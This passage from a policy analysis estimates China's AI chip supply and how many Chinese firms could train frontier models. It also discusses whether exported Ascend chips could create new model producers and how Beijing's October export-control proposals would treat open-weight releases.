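Several other organisations have trained sizeable models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a cluster that mixed Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, a rare example of one model trained on several makers' hardware. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to train Qianfan-VL, but that was continued pre-training, which starts from an existing model. MiniMax also publishes weights.

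No developer in the table has clearly shown that it can reach the frontier on Chinese hardware. Meituan has completed a large pre-training run on Chinese chips, but the resulting model, LongCat-2.0, is not a leading one. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much stronger models but still seem to keep Nvidia hardware for their most important runs, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

Outside China, all the candidates near the frontier are American. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-6) and Google (Gemini) lead, followed by xAI (Grok), Meta and Amazon (Ergo). Google trains on chips of its own design, Anthropic on a mixture of Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's, and OpenAI, xAI and Meta mainly on Nvidia's. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed. Nvidia's Nemotron family is one exception, but Nemotron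 3 Ultra is only about as strong as LongCat-2.0.

A rough count for December 2026 looks like this:

| Test | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the best model | 0 | about 3 |
| Within six months of it | 1–3 | 4–6 |
| At least as strong as GPT-5 | 3 or more, probably 5 | 5 or more |

These numbers rest on released models. A company with many chips, such as ByteDance, could have a stronger model that it has not released.

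### Three supply cases for China

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs. If none were used for inference, they would be enough for six clusters of 50,000, each big enough for one K3-scale programme. DeepSeek plans to use 160,000 of them for inference, which would leave enough for three clusters. If Huawei makes only half as many as estimated, DeepSeek's order would take them all.

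A K3-scale programme needs about 25,000 H100-equivalents for a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year, so to keep pace, a developer would need about 105,000 by mid-2027. A programme built around a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 520,000.

The next table shows how many programmes of each size China could support at once. It leaves out H20s and 950PRs, which suit inference better, and assumes that half of the remaining chips go to developing models and half to serving users.

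| Supply | H100-equivalents suited to training | K3-scale programmes | Programmes 4.2 times as large | Grok 4-scale programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DTs with Chinese memory | 120,000 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus Nvidia chips in China | 1.1 million | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Both, plus chips rented abroad | 2.1 million | 42 | 10 | 2 |

China could support two K3-scale programmes using only domestic memory, but none of the next size up. Even two may be too many, because CXMT seems to be behind schedule with its HBM. If CXMT caught up, the chips Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2027 would support about two of the larger programmes.

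With the Nvidia stock included, China has enough chips for 22 laboratories to build a model at K3's scale. Chips no longer limit the number, because fewer than 22 laboratories have the researchers, data and money to build one. For the larger programmes, the middle row's figure of five could be from three to nine, mostly because nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled in.

The bottom row depends on US licensing decisions. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses to license the existing rentals and providers comply, China falls back to the middle row in February 2027. New sales of H200s would raise the count. The 600,000 reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would be enough for nearly three more of the larger programmes, if the chips exist and the Chinese government lets them in.

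The table also omits about a million Ascend 910Cs with foreign-made memory. On paper they equal about 820,000 H100s in 16-bit formats, or half that for training in FP8. They could support several more programmes, but Huawei cannot replace them once the supply of that memory runs out.

All these numbers are upper limits, because they are calculated as if the country could divide its chips into clusters of any size. Hundreds of owners hold the chips at different sites, and different chip models rarely work well together in one training run. At Grok 4's scale, the figure of one or two programmes would require most of the country's best training chips to be in one or two places.

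### Spreading the chips or concentrating them

How China divides its chips affects both the number of producers and how close each can get to the frontier. The table shows the largest training run each firm could complete in 90 days if the 320,000 950DTs were divided equally.

| Firms | 950DTs each | FLOP in 90 days | Comparable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | over half of Grok 4's |
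| 2 | 160,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | twice GPT-5's |
| 6 | 53,000 | 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | twice Kimi K3's |
| 20 | 16,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about the same as Qwen3-Max's |

If the computing power is split equally among six firms instead of held by one, each has a sixth of it. At 4.2-fold growth a year, each firm's runs would reach a given size about 15 months later than a single firm's would. With 20 firms, the delay is about two years.

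Concentrating on a single programme also has drawbacks, because the whole supply then depends on one design and the country cannot learn which of several approaches works. Chinese laboratories offset some of the effects of being divided by publishing their methods. Hugging Face lists efficient designs that spread this way, including GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning technique, which American laboratories also adopted.

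Evidence from 2026 shows that the Chinese government decides what companies may import and what they should use it for, but has not chosen one or two national champions. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November. Equal shares of that size are consistent with a policy of keeping several firms competing, though the American licences also set limits for each company.

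Huawei's own sales look even more scattered. It sold about 1,000 systems with 910C chips to over 370 customers. If each system has 384 chips, the average customer got about 1,000 chips, enough to post-train a large model but far too few to pre-train one. A few customers may have bought far more than the average, and Meituan was probably one of them, given its cluster.

Access to chips also depends on how much a company can pay. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, which already had a long-term deal with Tencent, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Neither source says how much of this memory is HBM. If some is HBM, a rich company could secure memory for its own chips or for a supplier such as Cambricon, regardless of Huawei's priorities.

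DeepSeek is the clearest case of concentration. Its founder reportedly said it had been "allocated" its roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which suggests that someone other than DeepSeek set the number, possibly Huawei, which cannot meet demand, or the government. If DeepSeek later trained on the chips it wants for inference in Inner Mongolia, it would have the 160,000 chips in the table's second row.

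### Could exported Ascends create producers elsewhere?

The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Two governments are known potential customers.

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has offered to export 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, 1,408 of them are Ascend 950s for a cloud that would train AI models, and the data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government. At the utilisation and running time assumed above, the 1,408 chips would need almost five years to repeat K3's pre-training, and about ten months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a much smaller model from 2025.

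Malaysia's government is considering the Ascend 910C for a bigger project, a national AI system with a budget of 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), but it has not announced a supplier and the number of chips is unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* calls the plan the first known case of a foreign government preferring Chinese accelerators to American ones.

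Half of Malaysia's project budget would buy about 15,000 910Cs at the recent Chinese price of about 110,000 yuan each. On paper, these chips could repeat K3's final training run in about 100 days, but the full programme, including experiments and failed designs, would take them between 15 months and three years. Malaysia would also have to find researchers who know how to do the work. The project's stated purpose is to keep sensitive government data in the country, which doesn't require training a frontier model.

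A country that wanted to produce frontier weights with Huawei's Ascend chips would need roughly 50,000 950DTs. At 250,000 yuan each, the chips alone would cost about $1.9 billion, and the order would take a sixth of Huawei's estimated yearly output while Chinese customers are waiting for chips. New producers outside China are therefore unlikely while Ascends remain scarce.

The State Department is assembling a rival bid for Egypt with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt could still train its own models if that bid won. Washington could attach conditions to the sale, but American chips are faster, so the same number of them would bring Egypt closer to training its own models than Chinese ones would.

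Exported Ascends are much better suited to adapting models that others have published. The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 1,000 910Cs, which together have slightly more 16-bit computing power than Egypt's 1,408 Ascend 950s would. A government with such a system could change a published model's behaviour, including its safeguards, even if it could not train such a model itself.

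### Why one publisher is enough

Withholding dangerous weights achieves little if another developer publishes a model with the same abilities. Anyone can copy the published files, and nobody can recall them. Other companies can then build on the model cheaply. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, and developers have derived over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

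Suppose each of *n* producers would independently withhold a dangerous model with probability *p*:

*chance that all of them withhold = p<sup>n</sup>*

If each producer independently has a 90 per cent chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent for two producers, 53 per cent for six and 28 per cent for twelve. Having fewer producers makes it more likely that all will withhold, but even a single producer can decide to publish.

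In practice, developers' decisions about releasing weights affect each other. A government can order all its companies to withhold them, and Webster thinks Beijing certainly has the power to do this. If it did, the number of Chinese producers would hardly matter. Competition makes a developer more likely to publish when all the others withhold, because it would then win all the users who want a model they can download.

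An agreement also gets harder to reach over time, because cheaper training lets more developers cross the threshold. Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel falls far short of an agreement on weights, but the two governments could use it to discuss one.

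The chip controls could also affect how willing each producer is to publish its weights. Webster notes that a company short of chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own hardware, and the company still gains attention, investors and staff. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open release as China's way to compensate in software for hardware it cannot accumulate. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, also connects chip limits with Chinese developers' efforts to win users through open models.

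If they are right, tighter controls leave fewer Chinese producers but give each a stronger reason to publish. Moonshot fits the pattern, since it published K3 and had to turn away new subscribers for lack of computing power. ByteDance, one of the biggest buyers of chips, keeps its main Doubao models closed. But Alibaba also has many chips and has published many models, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. One willing publisher matters more for restraint than what the average producer does, and the start-ups with the fewest chips currently have the strongest open models.

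### Whether a lag gives defenders enough time

Withholding a model can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. American restrictions in 2026 worked partly in this way. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company switched both off worldwide because it could not check users' nationality. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work, was still available only to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times. Those organisations could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

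Tests of hacking skills in 2026 suggest that the delay is real but shrinking. K3 did far worse than the top American models at writing attacks, but Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that other open models were only four to seven months behind.

When the leading developers withhold their weights, defenders gain at most the time that the nearest developer willing to publish needs to catch up. More chips for that developer, or better access to American models for distillation, would shorten that time. A few months is enough to fix many software flaws, provided that someone finds them and users install the fixes, but developing new vaccines or replacing old industrial control systems takes years.

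### Whether Chinese firms will keep publishing

Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights for commercial reasons. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion in its latest funding round, and that it was already discussing another at $50 billion before a stock market listing. Shareholders may ask why the company gives away its most valuable product. A company with enough chips to serve its own users would also lose more sales by publishing its weights than one short of chips.

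Little of this had happened by late 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published major models during the year. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to download in October, just as Beijing proposed new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). MiniMax has registered current and forthcoming models with the government for open release and for licensing abroad (凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026)). It would have little reason to do so if it planned to stop publishing.

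One or two developers closing their models would make little difference. If Moonshot and DeepSeek closed their next models and Z.ai did not, the strongest open model might be a few months weaker. A larger effect would require all the producers past a threshold to stop releasing weights at about the same time, and the most likely cause would be a government order.

### Whether Beijing will impose its own limits

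The Chinese government spent much of 2026 considering such an order. Between June and early July, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including some not yet released. The Straits Times reports that in May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. Analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that stricter rules might be close because models such as GLM-5.2 were nearing the frontier.

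The rules the government proposed on 16 October are milder. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry want to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the proposals single out the highest-ranked models. But open release would get an automatic licence, which the state news agency Xinhua says is granted almost as soon as the developer files. The rules would not cover technology that is already public.

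The proposals treat different ways of using a model abroad quite differently:

| Activity | Treatment in the October proposals |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for software) | not covered |
| A developer publishes the weights of a model with restricted technology | automatic licence |
| A company installs such a model on its own cloud servers abroad | automatic licence possible |
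| A company installs such a model on a foreign customer's servers | export licence |
| Anyone exports AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | banned |
| Anyone exports AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | export licence |

The two rows on cyberattacks could matter most for frontier weights. A strong general model can write malicious code and find vulnerabilities, even if nobody built it for that purpose. If officials decide that such a model contains the banned technology, its developer cannot publish it. If they apply the ban only to specialised tools, developers can still release the strongest general models under the automatic licence.

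Until the list is final, exporters must register the technologies on it before transferring them abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, but the ministry's announcement requires only registration. Exporters must give details of the recipient, the destination country and the intended use, which suits a licence to one foreign customer far better than a file anyone can download.

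Registration still gives the government advance notice of a release, which it lacked before. Officials can act only before publication, since published technology falls outside the rules. They could now stop a particular model without a new law, by withholding a licence that is normally granted automatically.

Webster argues that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called both for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the strongest models need millions of dollars of hardware and the state already monitors the internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to trigger one.

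K3's poor results at writing attacks help to explain why Beijing let Moonshot publish it. Chinese officials worry that the United States could use Mythos against Chinese software, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has called for a Chinese equivalent. If a Chinese laboratory builds one and publishes its weights, anyone who wants to attack China could use it too.
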